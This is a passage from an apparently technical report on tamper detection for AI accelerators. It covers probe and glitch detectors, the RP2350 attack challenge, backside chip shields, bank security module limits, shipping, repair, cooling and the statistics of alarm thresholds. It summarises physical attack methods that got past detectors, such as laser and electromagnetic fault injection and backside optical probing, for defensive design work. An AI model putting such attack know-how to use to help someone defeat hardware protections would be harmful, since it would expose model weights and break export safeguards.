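| Hot | 190 ps | 209 ps |

A picosecond (ps) is a thousandth of a nanosecond. At normal temperature, a threshold of 180 ps distinguishes a wire with a probe from one without. On a hot chip, the same threshold gives a false alarm because the wire takes 190 ps even without a probe. On a cold chip, it misses the probe because the wire takes only 171 ps with one. No single threshold works at both temperatures, since a hot wire without a probe is slower than a cold wire with one.

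One remedy is to build a copy of the driving circuit on the same chip, connect it to a fixed load that nobody can touch, and compare the two delays. Heat slows both circuits by the same proportion, so at any temperature the ratio of their delays is 1 without a probe and 1.1 with one. *Physical Attack Detection and On-Demand Protection for Hardware Security* (2026), a doctoral thesis supervised by Mingoo Seok, one of PACTOR's designers, describes a detector for slower connections that uses such a copy, and a different circuit for connections that carry several billion bits a second. As with lines in a mesh, some error would remain if there were a hot spot near either the driving circuit or its copy, or if one aged faster than the other.

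The same group has since made the detector small enough to use widely. *TinyPAD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that works at 8 billion bits a second and takes up 166 square micrometres per wire. Detectors for a thousand wires would take up about 0.17 square millimetres, a tiny part of an accelerator. At 8 billion bits a second, each bit lasts 125 ps, so the 17 ps delay in the example would be 14% of a bit. A probe detector can reveal that someone has reached the circuit board, which encrypting the connection cannot do.

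### A public test of glitch detectors

Raspberry Pi's RP2350 is a cheap microcontroller, a small processor for controlling other devices. It has four glitch detectors, according to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*. They monitor the supply voltage with adjustable sensitivity and halt the chip when they detect a disturbance. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory. Nobody had succeeded after a month, so it extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize.

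By then the company had four valid entries, all of which needed physical access to the chip, and it paid each of them in full. One winner used a laser pulse to cause an error without triggering the voltage detectors. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired to evaluate the chip, got a similar result with electromagnetic pulses, whose effects were too local to disturb the detectors. Another entry read the memory with laboratory imaging equipment, which involves no glitch. The detectors did not measure any of these effects, so making them more sensitive would not have helped much.

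Hextree also found that, at the highest sensitivity, the detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to leave an attack feasible with some effort. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* says that the company lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and how much a laser attack costs. It gives no false alarm rate for the highest setting. That rate matters to anyone copying the design, because a microcontroller that halts on a false alarm can usually just restart, while an accelerator that erased its keys would lose far more.

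The challenge tested one inexpensive chip, and dedicated security chips have more kinds of sensor. Still, it is unusually good evidence because the attackers were independent and the company published their successes. The designers also used the results to add mitigations to a later revision of the chip, according to the talk *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*.

### Protecting the back of the chip

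The active shields described earlier cover only the front of the chip, so someone who removes the cooler can still read or disturb the circuits with infrared light through the back. Nagata and Miki (2024) call the back of the chip an emerging attack surface in *Si Substrate Backside*.

Until recently, chipmakers mostly left protecting the back of the chip to the customer. When a researcher recovered protected data from an older AMD chip by examining its back with light, AMD said in *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* that the chip's protection did not cover the attack. It advised customers at higher risk to consider coatings or enclosures that respond to tampering.

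In November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR, a family of three chips with built-in protection against physical attacks. The chips combine ordinary processors, AI circuits and reconfigurable logic. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that AMD bonds a second die containing sensors to the back of the main one, covering it completely. The sensors detect physical attacks, and the chip will not start if someone has tampered with the second die or removed it. AMD also describes a "cryptographic binding" between the two dies but has not explained the term. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* takes it to mean that an attacker could not simply substitute another sensor die.

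The chips also have a second glitch detector, which can catch glitches that hit two supply voltages at once. The sensor die addresses attacks from behind that a voltage detector may miss completely.

AMD states that the protection applies only to specified methods of attack and that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". It sets out those methods in documentation that its public product page does not link to. The first samples are due in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028, so independent researchers have had nothing to test. The announcement gives no false alarm rate. If heat or age damaged the sensor die or its bond and the chip registered the damage as tampering, the owner's chip would no longer start.

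Versal TR is designed for uses such as defence and network equipment. A data-centre accelerator would be harder to protect in this way because its heat has to leave through the back. The B200 produces 1,200 watts from two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, or 0.75 watts per square millimetre. An extra layer of silicon a tenth of a millimetre thick would make the circuits only about 0.6 °C hotter, because silicon conducts heat well, but a layer of ordinary polymer a hundredth of a millimetre thick could add 25 °C. The French research institute CEA-Leti showed an earlier back shield in 2017 that had its metal lines inside polymer. For an accelerator, the material that bonds the layers may therefore matter more than the sensors.

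## Ordinary events that resemble an attack: power cuts, shipping, cooling and repair

Over its life, an AI accelerator travels by lorry and aircraft, sits in warehouses, loses power, and has its hoses and cables replaced, and each of these events can disturb a detector. Hardware security modules, which protect banks' cryptographic keys, have faced many of the same events for decades, and their makers publish the conditions that cause the modules to erase their secrets.

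### The limits on bank modules

The IBM 4769, a plug-in card with a battery-powered detector, has two reactions to abnormal conditions, according to its security policy (IBM, 2021). If conditions are moderately abnormal, the card stays in reset until they pass and keeps its keys. If conditions are extreme or the mesh is damaged, the card erases its keys in less than a millisecond and becomes permanently unusable. The Atalla module, formerly an HP product, makes the same distinction, according to Utimaco's *Atalla Cryptographic Subsystem Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2025).

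| Condition | IBM 4769 | Atalla |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Stops below 0 °C, erases below −38 °C | Stops at 5 °C, erases at −20 °C |
| Heat | Stops above 83 °C, erases above 90 °C | Stops at 63 °C, erases at 100 °C |
| Low main supply | Stops below 4.76 V (5 V supply) | Stops below 9.6 V (12 V supply) |
| High main supply | Stops above 5.89 V, erases above 6.28 V (5 V supply) | Stops above 14.4 V (12 V supply) |
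| Low battery | Erases below 2.4 V | Erases below 8 V |

An ordinary power cut only stops the IBM card or the Atalla module, because a battery keeps the detector running. The IBM card resets when its 5-volt supply falls by about 5%, while the Atalla module tolerates a 20% drop on its 12-volt supply. A reset does little harm to a bank with a second card, but in a large training run, where thousands of accelerators work in step, resetting one can stop them all.

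IBM (2023) lists the same temperature limits for the newer 4770 and reports testing the hardness of its enclosure at −42 and 93 °C. Both temperatures are just outside the limits at which the device erases its keys, even allowing for the sensor's error of two or three degrees. The enclosure therefore only has to stay hard at temperatures where the device still holds keys.

### Shipping and installation

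Each IBM 4769 leaves the factory with a device key that proves it is genuine. IBM (2021) warns in the installation manual that a card that loses this key, through tampering or by accident, can never work again. The manual allows shipping at −34 to 60 °C. The card erases its keys if it gets too cold, and because that limit is accurate only to within three degrees, some cards may erase them at −35 °C, one degree below the shipping minimum. *Tamper Resistance* reports that aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, and that some security modules bought on eBay arrived dead.

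IBM recommends shipping the card in its original box, with foam, a drying agent and bags of isothermal gel that have been kept at room temperature for some time. The gel gives off heat as it cools, and much more if it freezes. Suppose a small foam box loses 0.3 watts for each degree between inside and outside. With the inside at 0 °C and the cargo hold at −40 °C, it loses 12 watts. A kilogram of water-based gel releases about 334 kilojoules as it freezes, which would make up for that loss for nearly eight hours.

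A rack of accelerators weighs more than a tonne, so its interior would cool slowly, but a mesh or temperature sensor on its outer surface would cool much sooner. Warming up may also be a problem, because IBM lists the rate of temperature change among the causes of erasure but publishes no limit for it. A customer therefore can't tell how quickly a cold card can safely return to room temperature.

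The manual also warns about vibration, knocks, crushing and bending, any of which could crack a mesh line. The 4769 has no X-ray sensor, so an airport scanner should not set it off, but a scanner might set off a module with a radiation alarm.

A manufacturer could avoid all these false alarms by shipping accelerators without secrets and switching on the detector at the destination, but the detector would then miss any intrusion along the way. Seals and a comparison with factory measurements would partly make up for this, if the manufacturer sends the measurements separately and the receiving staff make the comparison.

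Installation can also cause false alarms. When a cold machine enters a warm, humid room, water condenses on it and can change the capacitance of exposed lines. A PUF enclosure might also produce the wrong key if someone switches it on before it has warmed up. Waiting a few hours would usually solve both problems, but operators rushing to install thousands of machines may not want to wait.

### What to do about lost power

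A sensor can't detect an intrusion without power, and when the power returns, the device can't distinguish a substation failure from someone cutting the supply before opening the case. A cautious designer may therefore treat every unmonitored period as a possible intrusion, as the designers of the radio monitor did. One long outage could then trigger every detector in a data centre at once, so spare machines in the same building would not help.

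A battery keeps the detector running through an outage, but it eventually runs down. Garb and colleagues list a shorter device lifetime and greater sensitivity to the environment among the drawbacks of battery-backed enclosures. Both bank modules erase their keys when the battery gets too low, so failing to replace it in time erases the keys just as drilling into the module would.

The battery also has to power whatever measurement the designer chooses. Utimaco lists a battery requirement of 100 milliwatts, which is probably a maximum rather than the usual consumption. At that rate, six weeks at sea would take about 100 watt-hours, more than a typical laptop battery holds. A simple wire loop needs far less power but can't detect nearly as much.

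Replacing the battery is risky. The 4769 has two coin cells, and under the manual's procedure, the technician takes the card out of the server and powers it through a USB cable before removing them. If the cable slips out while the cells are missing, the card erases its keys. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators and each needs a new battery every five years. Its technicians would replace about 55 batteries a day. If one replacement in a thousand went wrong, the company would lose 20 accelerators a year. A holder that lets technicians change the battery while the machine is running would avoid most of this risk.

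The 4769 gives a low-battery warning at 2.75 volts. Its manual lists the battery as dead below 2.0 volts, but its security policy puts erasure at 2.4 volts, as does the 4770's. Anyone relying on the manual would expect a margin of 0.75 volts after the warning, but the real margin is probably 0.35 volts.

A second remedy is to check the enclosure at the next start-up, which a PUF enclosure does without a battery. The check reveals only changes that last until the power returns. It can miss someone who got in through an existing opening, or who repaired the mesh well enough for error correction to hide the remaining damage. It also can't stop an intruder from reading a secret that the device stores unencrypted.

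The third remedy is authorized re-enrolment, in which a trusted person inspects the machine after an outage or repair, records new reference measurements and allows it to restart. This saves machines that an automatic rule would have destroyed, but, as with the radio monitor, the new reference is only as trustworthy as the inspection.

A designer can combine these methods. The battery-powered detector could run until its battery dies, and a start-up check could then take over, with an inspector called only if that check fails too. A flat battery would reduce protection but would not destroy the accelerator. This is probably a good trade-off for a model's owner worried about thieves. An exporter worried about the buyer might disagree, because the buyer could let the battery run down deliberately.

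### What the certification standards require

The current US standard for these modules is FIPS 140-3, set out in NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It builds on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, whose third edition is *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025).

The security testing company atsec (2019) explains that, at level 3, opening a removable cover or door must trigger a tamper response. At level 4, the response must protect the whole envelope, so that drilling through a wall also triggers it. A level 4 module must also have defences against fault injection, meaning glitches and similar disturbances.

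The standards also set out two approaches to abnormal temperature and voltage. Under environmental failure protection (EFP), sensors monitor temperature and voltage, and the module shuts down or erases its secrets if either goes outside the permitted range. Under environmental failure testing (EFT), a laboratory exposes the module to abnormal conditions and checks that it stays secure. Level 3 modules may use either approach, but level 4 modules must use EFP, according to atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020).

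The choice between EFT and EFP affects false alarms. A module that passes EFT needs no temperature alarm, so a cold aircraft can't set one off, but its security depends on how well the laboratory's tests represent what an attacker might do. A level 4 module has to react to the cold, but it can do so by shutting down, which does much less damage than erasure. The Atalla module is certified only to level 3, yet it uses EFP and responds with both shutdown and erasure.

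Certification is therefore weak evidence that a detector would be practical in an AI data centre, because the levels grade protection against attack and set no maximum rate of false alarms. A manufacturer could presumably certify an enclosure that erased its keys every winter without being attacked, as long as it also erased them during an attack.

The rules are still changing, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) lists new guidance on environmental testing, added on 20 November. The 4769 has an overall level 4 rating under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, but NIST's *Certificate #4079* now has historical status. The listed reason is "sunsetting", which means that the validation expired, not that someone broke the card.

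### Getting the heat out

The IBM 4769 draws at most about 23 watts, while a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The extra heat requires larger openings for cooling and leaves less time to react when the cooling fails.

Suppose a pump stops and the chip's heat goes into a copper cold plate weighing half a kilogram. Copper needs about 385 joules per kilogram to warm by one degree, so the plate warms at

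1,200 W / (0.5 kg × 385 J/kg·°C) ≈ 6 °C per second.

IBM's reset limit is 7 °C below its erasure limit. At this rate, the plate would cross that gap in just over a second, whereas the 4769's 23 watts would take about a minute to warm the same plate by 7 °C. The Atalla module's 37 °C gap would take about six seconds to cross. Resetting the chip cuts most of the heat output, so a quick reset should prevent erasure. But if the reset fails or the sensor responds slowly, a broken pump could destroy the keys. An accelerator would therefore need a wider gap than IBM's. It would also need higher limits, because its silicon often runs hot in normal use.

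Coolant also has to pass through the enclosure. The 72 GPUs in a rack could give off 86 kilowatts. Removing that heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about two litres a second, which needs a pipe 36 mm wide if the water flows at two metres a second. The pipe would be 120 times as wide as the 0.3 mm hole that the fine mesh described earlier can reliably detect. Air cooling needs larger openings, even for one chip. A 1,200-watt chip needs about 66 litres of air a second if the air warms by 15 °C. At five metres a second, that requires an inlet of about 130 square centimetres and an outlet at least as large.

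To guard these openings, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, while a radio monitor checks the foam's shape. Dust in the foam would gradually restrict the airflow and might change the radio reading. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to the building's coolant at the boundary. This keeps outside liquid away from the chips but puts the inner loop's pump and seals where they are hard to service.

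They also consider placing the boundary between the chip and its cooler, where the tamper sensor would have to be a very thin layer that conducts heat well. A technician could then replace a leaking cold plate without opening the enclosure, but would have to lift the heavy metal plate off the sensor and press a new one onto it. The sensor would have to tolerate pressure and scratches from careful maintenance and still detect someone scraping through it.

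Leaks can also look like tampering. Water stores about 80 times as much electric charge as air in the same space, so drops on an unshielded capacitive mesh would change its readings considerably. Coolant that conducts electricity could short exposed lines together, and a puddle would absorb radio waves. A moisture sensor could identify the cause, but the machine should not ignore its tamper detector until the leak dries up, because an intruder could spill water on purpose.

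### Large enclosures and frequent repairs

Accelerators fail often enough for repair to affect the design. Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3 is a useful baseline, although it covers H100s, an older generation than the B200. Meta classed 419 of the run's 466 interruptions as unexpected, and attributed 148 of those to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 faults occurred over about 2,400 chip-years, a rate of 9% per chip per year. At that rate, a rack of 72 would have between six and seven faults a year, or about one every eight weeks.

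Some of these faults would clear after a reset. If only a quarter were permanent, a rack would still lose six or seven chips over four years. If nobody were allowed to open the rack during that time, the failures would build up gradually, and the loss would average about 4.6% of its computing capacity over the four years. That is more than the 1 to 2% in extra cost that Petrie and Aarne think a data centre would normally accept, and close to the 5% they suggest for a legal requirement. The owner could be 99% sure only that at least 59 of the 72 chips would still work at the end.

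Whether the remaining working chips are still useful depends on how they are connected. Petrie and Aarne point out that spare chips are easier to use in a system like Nvidia's NVL72, where the GPUs communicate through central switches, than in the grids that Google uses for its TPUs, where a dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. The worst faults for a sealed rack are in shared parts. A leaking pipe or failed power connection could idle all 72 chips, even if a technician could fix it in ten minutes.

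A small enclosure around each accelerator leaves pipes, cables and power supplies outside, where ordinary staff can work on them. A failed chip goes to the manufacturer in its sealed enclosure, and a new one takes its place. But each rack needs 72 detectors and batteries, and each enclosure has to fit closely around its chip and cooler.

Sealing individual server trays is a possible compromise. Technicians could replace a faulty tray with a sealed spare, much as a bank replaces a security module. Each compute tray in an NVL72 holds four GPUs, so one dead GPU would take three good ones out of service until someone with permission opens the tray. Trays look more practical than racks for now, mainly because a rack would have to stay sealed through too many small faults.

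### Opening with permission

By about 2000, according to *Tamper Resistance*, the better bank modules kept batteries and other replaceable parts away from the sensors and key memory, so engineers could maintain them without opening the part that holds the keys. The IBM 4769 likewise has its batteries on a separate board. It has no maintenance role, so no command gives an engineer access while the keys remain.

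When someone removes an Atalla card from its host, the card keeps its data but suspends its work until an authorized person sends a "resume" command. This is a sensible response to a possible repair or theft, because no sensor can determine why someone pulled out the card. It would also suit an accelerator tray, provided that a thief can't obtain the authorization along with the hardware.

If a repair requires opening the enclosure, the safest procedure is to erase the secrets first. IBM's policy for an older card, the 4764, describes a jumper wire that the owner can remove to destroy the secrets before the card leaves the site. An AI company could also erase its secrets before a repair, and would lose little if it kept encrypted copies of the model elsewhere. After the repair, it would inspect the machine, record new reference measurements and load new keys. If the detector protects an export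 agreement, the exporter would also have to approve the machine's new identity, and a cluster with frequent repairs might need the exporter's inspectors on site permanently.

*Tamper Resistance* describes the maintenance engineer as a difficult opponent, who could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks tried to prevent this by splitting each master key between two staff, but managers often gave both parts to the engineer to save trouble. Guards who accompanied engineers seldom understood the work well enough to notice anything wrong. In a data centre with daily repairs, supervision would probably become just as casual unless the checks were quick and done by someone outside the repair team.

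### Storage and disposal

A retired accelerator may spend months in a warehouse while its battery runs down. Erasing its keys at that point protects the old owner's secrets, but if the accelerator also disables itself, it loses its resale value. The owner therefore has a reason to remove the secrets and switch off the detector properly before the battery runs out. The Atalla module lets its user erase the keys by removing the batteries.

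But erasure can leave traces. *Tamper Resistance* reports that one security module had used the same master keys for so many years that they left an imprint in its memory. When the power came back on, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values, enough to recover the keys. Overwriting the memory once does not necessarily remove the imprint, so designers have to prevent it while the device is in use, for example by regularly inverting the stored bits.

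## Deciding when to fire: thresholds, rare attacks and several sensors

A cold aircraft hold, a failed pump and a drill can all produce the same sensor reading, and the trigger has to fire or not based on that reading alone. Detection theory is the mathematics of such decisions. Radar researchers did much of the early work in the 1940s and 1950s because they had to tell faint echoes from noise. The problem is harder for a tamper detector because intrusions are very rare and a false alarm may destroy the hardware.

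### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a manufacturer records many benign readings, taken from an undisturbed enclosure, and plots how often each value occurs. The plot often looks roughly like a bell curve, or normal distribution. Readings taken during intrusions form another curve, shifted to one side. In the example below, both curves have the same width, and the benign curve peaks at 0 and the intrusion curve at 4, measured in standard deviations. The trigger fires on any reading above the threshold.

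| Threshold | Benign readings that cause a false alarm | Intrusion readings that the trigger misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a designer needs a better sensor or quieter conditions to move the curves apart or make them narrower.

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks in their desktop PC, using a narrow radio band and random patterns on the reflecting panel. With the fan off, they set the threshold at the highest undisturbed reading, and the detector missed 24% of needle insertions. When they turned the fan on and kept the same threshold, 83% of undisturbed readings caused a false alarm. When they raised the threshold until the false alarms stopped, the detector missed 77% of insertions.

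Setting the threshold at the highest undisturbed reading, as in the ten-day server test, rules out false alarms during the test but not afterwards. If *n* readings all come from the same conditions, the next one exceeds them all with probability 1/(*n* + 1). For 250 readings, that is 0.4%. A detector that takes 20 readings a second would give a false alarm about every 13 seconds.

### The cost rule

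The best threshold depends on how common intrusions are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p*₀(*x*) and *p*₁(*x*) be the heights of the benign and intrusion curves at a reading *x*. Let π₀ and π₁ be the proportions of benign occasions and intrusions, and let *C*_F and *C*_M be the harm from a false alarm and from a missed intrusion.

Among all occasions that produce the reading *x*, the benign ones are proportional to π₀*p*₀(*x*) and the intrusions to π₁*p*₁(*x*). Firing at *x* therefore has an expected cost proportional to π₀*p*₀(*x*)*C*_F, and not firing has one proportional to π₁*p*₁(*x*)*C*_M. The trigger should fire when not firing would cost more, which is when

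*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*) > (π₀/π₁) × (*C*_F/*C*_M).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is under an intrusion than under a benign event. The right side is the prior odds that an occasion is benign, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a missed intrusion.

*Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak, 2011) derives a slightly more general rule that also counts the losses from correct decisions. A tamper detector has such losses because a correct alarm erases the keys, just as a false alarm does. *C*_M should therefore be the loss from a missed intrusion minus the loss from a correct alarm.

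For the two curves in the example, the likelihood ratio at a reading *x* is e^(4*x* − 8). It equals 1 where the curves cross, at *x* = 2, and reaches about 55 at *x* = 3. Suppose one occasion in a million is an intrusion, and missing it is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio then has to exceed 1,000 for the trigger to fire, which puts the threshold at a reading of 3.7, and the trigger misses 39% of intrusions. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the ratio has to exceed a million, so the threshold rises to 5.5 and the trigger misses 93% of intrusions.

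An exporter and a buyer arguing about the same chip could each be using one of those two cost ratios. Both would be applying the rule correctly, so better statistics would not settle the argument.

Rough guesses about costs and attack rates are still usable, because the threshold depends on their logarithm. In the example, a tenfold error in either one moves the threshold by only 0.6 standard deviations. Not knowing the intrusion curve is a worse problem. Nowak's derivation assumes the designer knows both curves exactly. A manufacturer can record benign readings for months, but the intrusion curve depends on the tool, place and method the attacker chooses. In practice, designers often decide how many false alarms they can accept and set the threshold from the benign curve alone.

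### Why most alarms are false

People tend to leave the prior odds out of such judgements, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

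Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for break-ins, using the example of a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two real intrusions. Even if the software catches all 20, its false alarm rate has to be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching only 70% of them at the same false alarm rate lowers that share to 58%, so the detection rate matters much less than the false alarm rate. With 100 false alarms a day and at most two real alarms, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would pay attention to alarms that were so rarely real.

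A tamper response is usually automatic, so no one can dismiss a false alarm before it takes effect. Under the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a false alarm could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Consider a fleet of 100,000 accelerators with one false alarm per 1,000 chip-years. Suppose one real intrusion happens each year somewhere in the fleet, and the detector catches 95% of such intrusions. In an average year the fleet has

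100,000/1,000 = 100 false alarms

and 0.95 real ones. The share of alarms that are real is 0.95/100.95, or 0.94%. A perfect detection rate would raise it only to 0.99%. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could give only one false alarm per 105,000 chip-years.

The trigger can still be worth using. The owner loses 100 chips a year to false alarms and stops 0.95 intrusions, so the detector is worthwhile if a missed intrusion does more harm than losing about 105 chips. The theft of a leading model's weights could easily do that much harm, but one chip exceeding its computing limit would not. The 100 lost chips are also few compared with the roughly 9,000 GPU faults that a fleet of this size would have at the rate Meta reported. The low share of real alarms matters more when people interpret a dead chip, because an inspector who treated every dead chip as proof of tampering would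 be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

A lack of alarms is more trustworthy than an alarm, but mostly because intrusions are rare anyway. The chance that a given chip is physically intruded on this year is one in 100,000. If its detector stays silent, the chance falls to about one in two million.

One intrusion a year is an assumption, and the real rate would vary with the circumstances. If half of all intrusions happened during the 1% of the time when technicians had access to the machine, an intrusion would be 50 times as likely then as on average. In the two-curve example, that would justify lowering the threshold by about one standard deviation during access, but only if the technicians' work did not disturb the sensors, and it usually would. A state that decides to break an agreement may attack all its chips in the same week, and a threshold based on one intrusion a year would be far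 too high for that week.

### From a yearly rate to a threshold

A false alarm rate per chip-year has to become a probability for each reading before a designer can set a threshold. The capacitance cover described earlier takes one full set of readings every 50 milliseconds. That is 20 a second, or about 631 million a year. One false alarm per 1,000 chip-years therefore allows a probability per reading of

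1/(1,000 × 631,000,000) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹²,

or 1.6 in a trillion. If the noise follows a normal distribution and each reading is independent of the others, the threshold has to be 7.0 standard deviations above the benign average.

An intrusion has to shift the sensor by about 8.6 standard deviations for a single reading to exceed that threshold 95% of the time. The intrusion in the earlier example shifts it by 4, so any one reading would stay below the threshold 99.9% of the time.

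Taking more readings raises the threshold only slightly. *Capacitive Multi-Channel Security Sensor IC for Tamper-Resistant Enclosures* presents a chip that measures a similar 16-by-16 electrode mesh in 19.7 milliseconds. Reading two and a half times as often would raise the threshold only from 7.0 to 7.1. Applying a separate limit to each of 128 values, with the same total allowance for false alarms, would raise it to about 7.6. These increases are small because a bell curve falls so steeply this far from its centre that raising the threshold slightly removes most of the remaining false alarms.

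Real noise rarely falls off so steeply, because the most extreme readings usually have a different cause from the ordinary ones. Suppose a loose connector makes one reading in a billion ten times as noisy as normal. Each chip would have one such reading about every 19 months, which few tests would catch. But a reading that noisy exceeds the threshold 24% of the time, so the fleet would have more than 15,000 false alarms a year instead of 100. To check the threshold directly, a manufacturer would need about 1,000 chip-years of undisturbed readings to expect even one false alarm.

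The readings are not independent either. When a machine warms up, thousands of consecutive readings move together. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, the undisturbed readings followed the server's three-hour load cycle for ten days. At one reading every 50 milliseconds, ten days would produce 17 million readings but cover only 80 load cycles, so the sample size for estimating how far heat can shift the sensor's readings is closer to 80.

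Dependence between readings has one mild benefit. If a hot afternoon pushes 10,000 consecutive readings over the threshold, the owner has one false alarm, not 10,000. But the same heat may cause a false alarm on every machine in the building.

### Combining several sensors

Sensors that measure different things can check one another. Suppose an enclosure has three, and on a given occasion each has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting an intrusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three give a false alarm is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%.

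The table also covers the case where one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a shared cause, such as a power fault, that trips all three sensors. The shared cause then occurs on 0.1% of occasions.

| The trigger fires when | False alarms, independent | False alarms, with a shared cause | Intrusions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor fires | 2.97% | 2.8% | 99.9% |
| At least two fire | 0.03% | 0.12% | 97.2% |
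| All three fire | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 72.9% |

If errors are independent, requiring two sensors to agree cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 compared with accepting an alarm from any one, and lowers detection by less than three percentage points. Requiring all three cuts false alarms by another factor of 300. With the shared cause, no voting rule can get the false alarm rate below 0.1%, so requiring the third sensor barely reduces false alarms and still lowers detection by another 24 percentage points.

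With independent errors, all three sensors firing is 729,000 times as likely during an intrusion as on a benign occasion. With the shared cause, this likelihood ratio drops to about 730, while the ratio for exactly two sensors firing is about 1,000. Two alarms out of three are then slightly stronger evidence of an intrusion than three, because a power fault may be the best explanation when all the sensors fire at once.

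It helps to choose sensors whose false alarms have few causes in common. Heat changes both capacitance and radio readings, but it does not let light into a sealed package for a light sensor to detect. Sensors of different kinds may still share a power supply, a reference voltage or the software that reads them. Missed intrusions can also have a shared cause. If 5% of intrusions disturb none of the three sensors, no rule for combining their readings can detect more than 95% of intrusions, even if the table suggests a higher rate.

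Petrie and Aarne favour the most sensitive rule, in which any sensor in a network can trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole detector by defeating one part. A two-out-of-three rule gives up some of this protection, since defeating two sensors is enough. The drawback of the more sensitive rule is that all the sensors have to share the allowance for false alarms. If 100 sensors share an allowance of one false alarm per 1,000 chip-years, each can have only one per 100,000 years. For normally distributed noise, meeting that limit raises each threshold by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is acceptable. A sensor that fails every 50 years because of a bad solder joint cannot come close to meeting it.

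Voting also ignores how strongly each sensor responded. When errors are independent, a designer can multiply the sensors' likelihood ratios, so that one extreme reading outweighs two that are slightly low. This uses the evidence better but requires an intrusion curve for every sensor. Combining measurements badly can be worse than using one. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor for abnormal behaviour in small AI devices. At a 1% false alarm rate, a single measurement detected 82% of inputs with badly distorted contrast, while a standard statistical combination of eight measurements detected 28%.

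### Waiting for more readings

A trigger can also combine readings from the same sensor over time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer networks, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. For hardware, the simplest form of waiting is a persistence check, such as Götte and Scheuermann's rule to fire only after several suspicious readings in a row.

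If the readings are independent and each has a probability *p* of exceeding the threshold, the probability that three in a row exceed it is *p*³. To keep that probability at 1.6 in a trillion, *p* can be as high as 1.2 in 10,000, which lowers the threshold from 7.0 to 3.7 standard deviations. The two extra readings add 100 milliseconds. Requiring three high readings in a row works well against false alarms from a static discharge or a contact that opens for an instant. It does little against false alarms from heat, because if one reading is high, the next two almost certainly are as well.

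A cumulative-sum test also uses readings that are only slightly high. It keeps a running total,

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*),

where *x*(*t*) is the latest reading in standard deviations and *k* is half the shift that the designer wants to detect. The trigger fires when the total passes a limit. For a shift of 2, *k* is 1. While nothing is wrong, each reading lowers the total by 1 on average, and it stays near zero. After an intrusion, each reading raises it by 1 on average. A limit of about 13 gives one false alarm per 1,000 chip-years, and the total takes about 14 readings to reach it.

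For normal, independent noise, the number of readings needed is roughly

*n* ≈ 2 ln(*T*)/*d*²,

where *d* is the shift and *T* is the average number of readings between false alarms. For the fleet, *T* is 631 billion and its natural logarithm is 27.2. The table compares the average delay with that of a plain threshold at 7.0, assuming that the intrusion leaves a lasting shift.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Delay with a plain threshold | Delay with a cumulative sum |
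|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 years | 2.7 seconds |
| 2 | 1.7 days | 0.7 seconds |
| 4 | 34 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 8 | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |

The improvement for small shifts is large, but even 0.2 seconds may be too long. Once an intruder can reach the wires that carry a key, extracting the key could take only milliseconds. If the trigger has to fire within 200 milliseconds of the first disturbance, there is time for four readings, and the formula gives a minimum detectable shift of about 3.7 standard deviations. With readings every 19.7 milliseconds, there is time for ten, and the minimum falls to about 2.4, provided that the faster readings are no noisier.

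How much time the trigger has depends on the physical work the intruder must do. If a drill disturbs the mesh several seconds before anything can reach the key, a slow and careful test may be enough. Leaving empty space or hard material between the sensor and the key can provide that time. A designer can also run two tests together, with a high threshold that acts on one reading and a cumulative sum that catches smaller, lasting changes. The two tests must share the allowance for false alarms, but giving each half makes them only slightly less sensitive.

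A cumulative sum test is very sensitive to slow benign changes. In principle, it could detect a lasting shift of 0.1 standard deviations in about four and a half minutes, and a room that warms by a degree could easily cause such a shift. A designer therefore has to remove the drift before using the test.

### Following slow drift

One way to remove drift is to let the reference follow the readings. After each reading, the detector moves the reference a small fraction λ of the way towards it:

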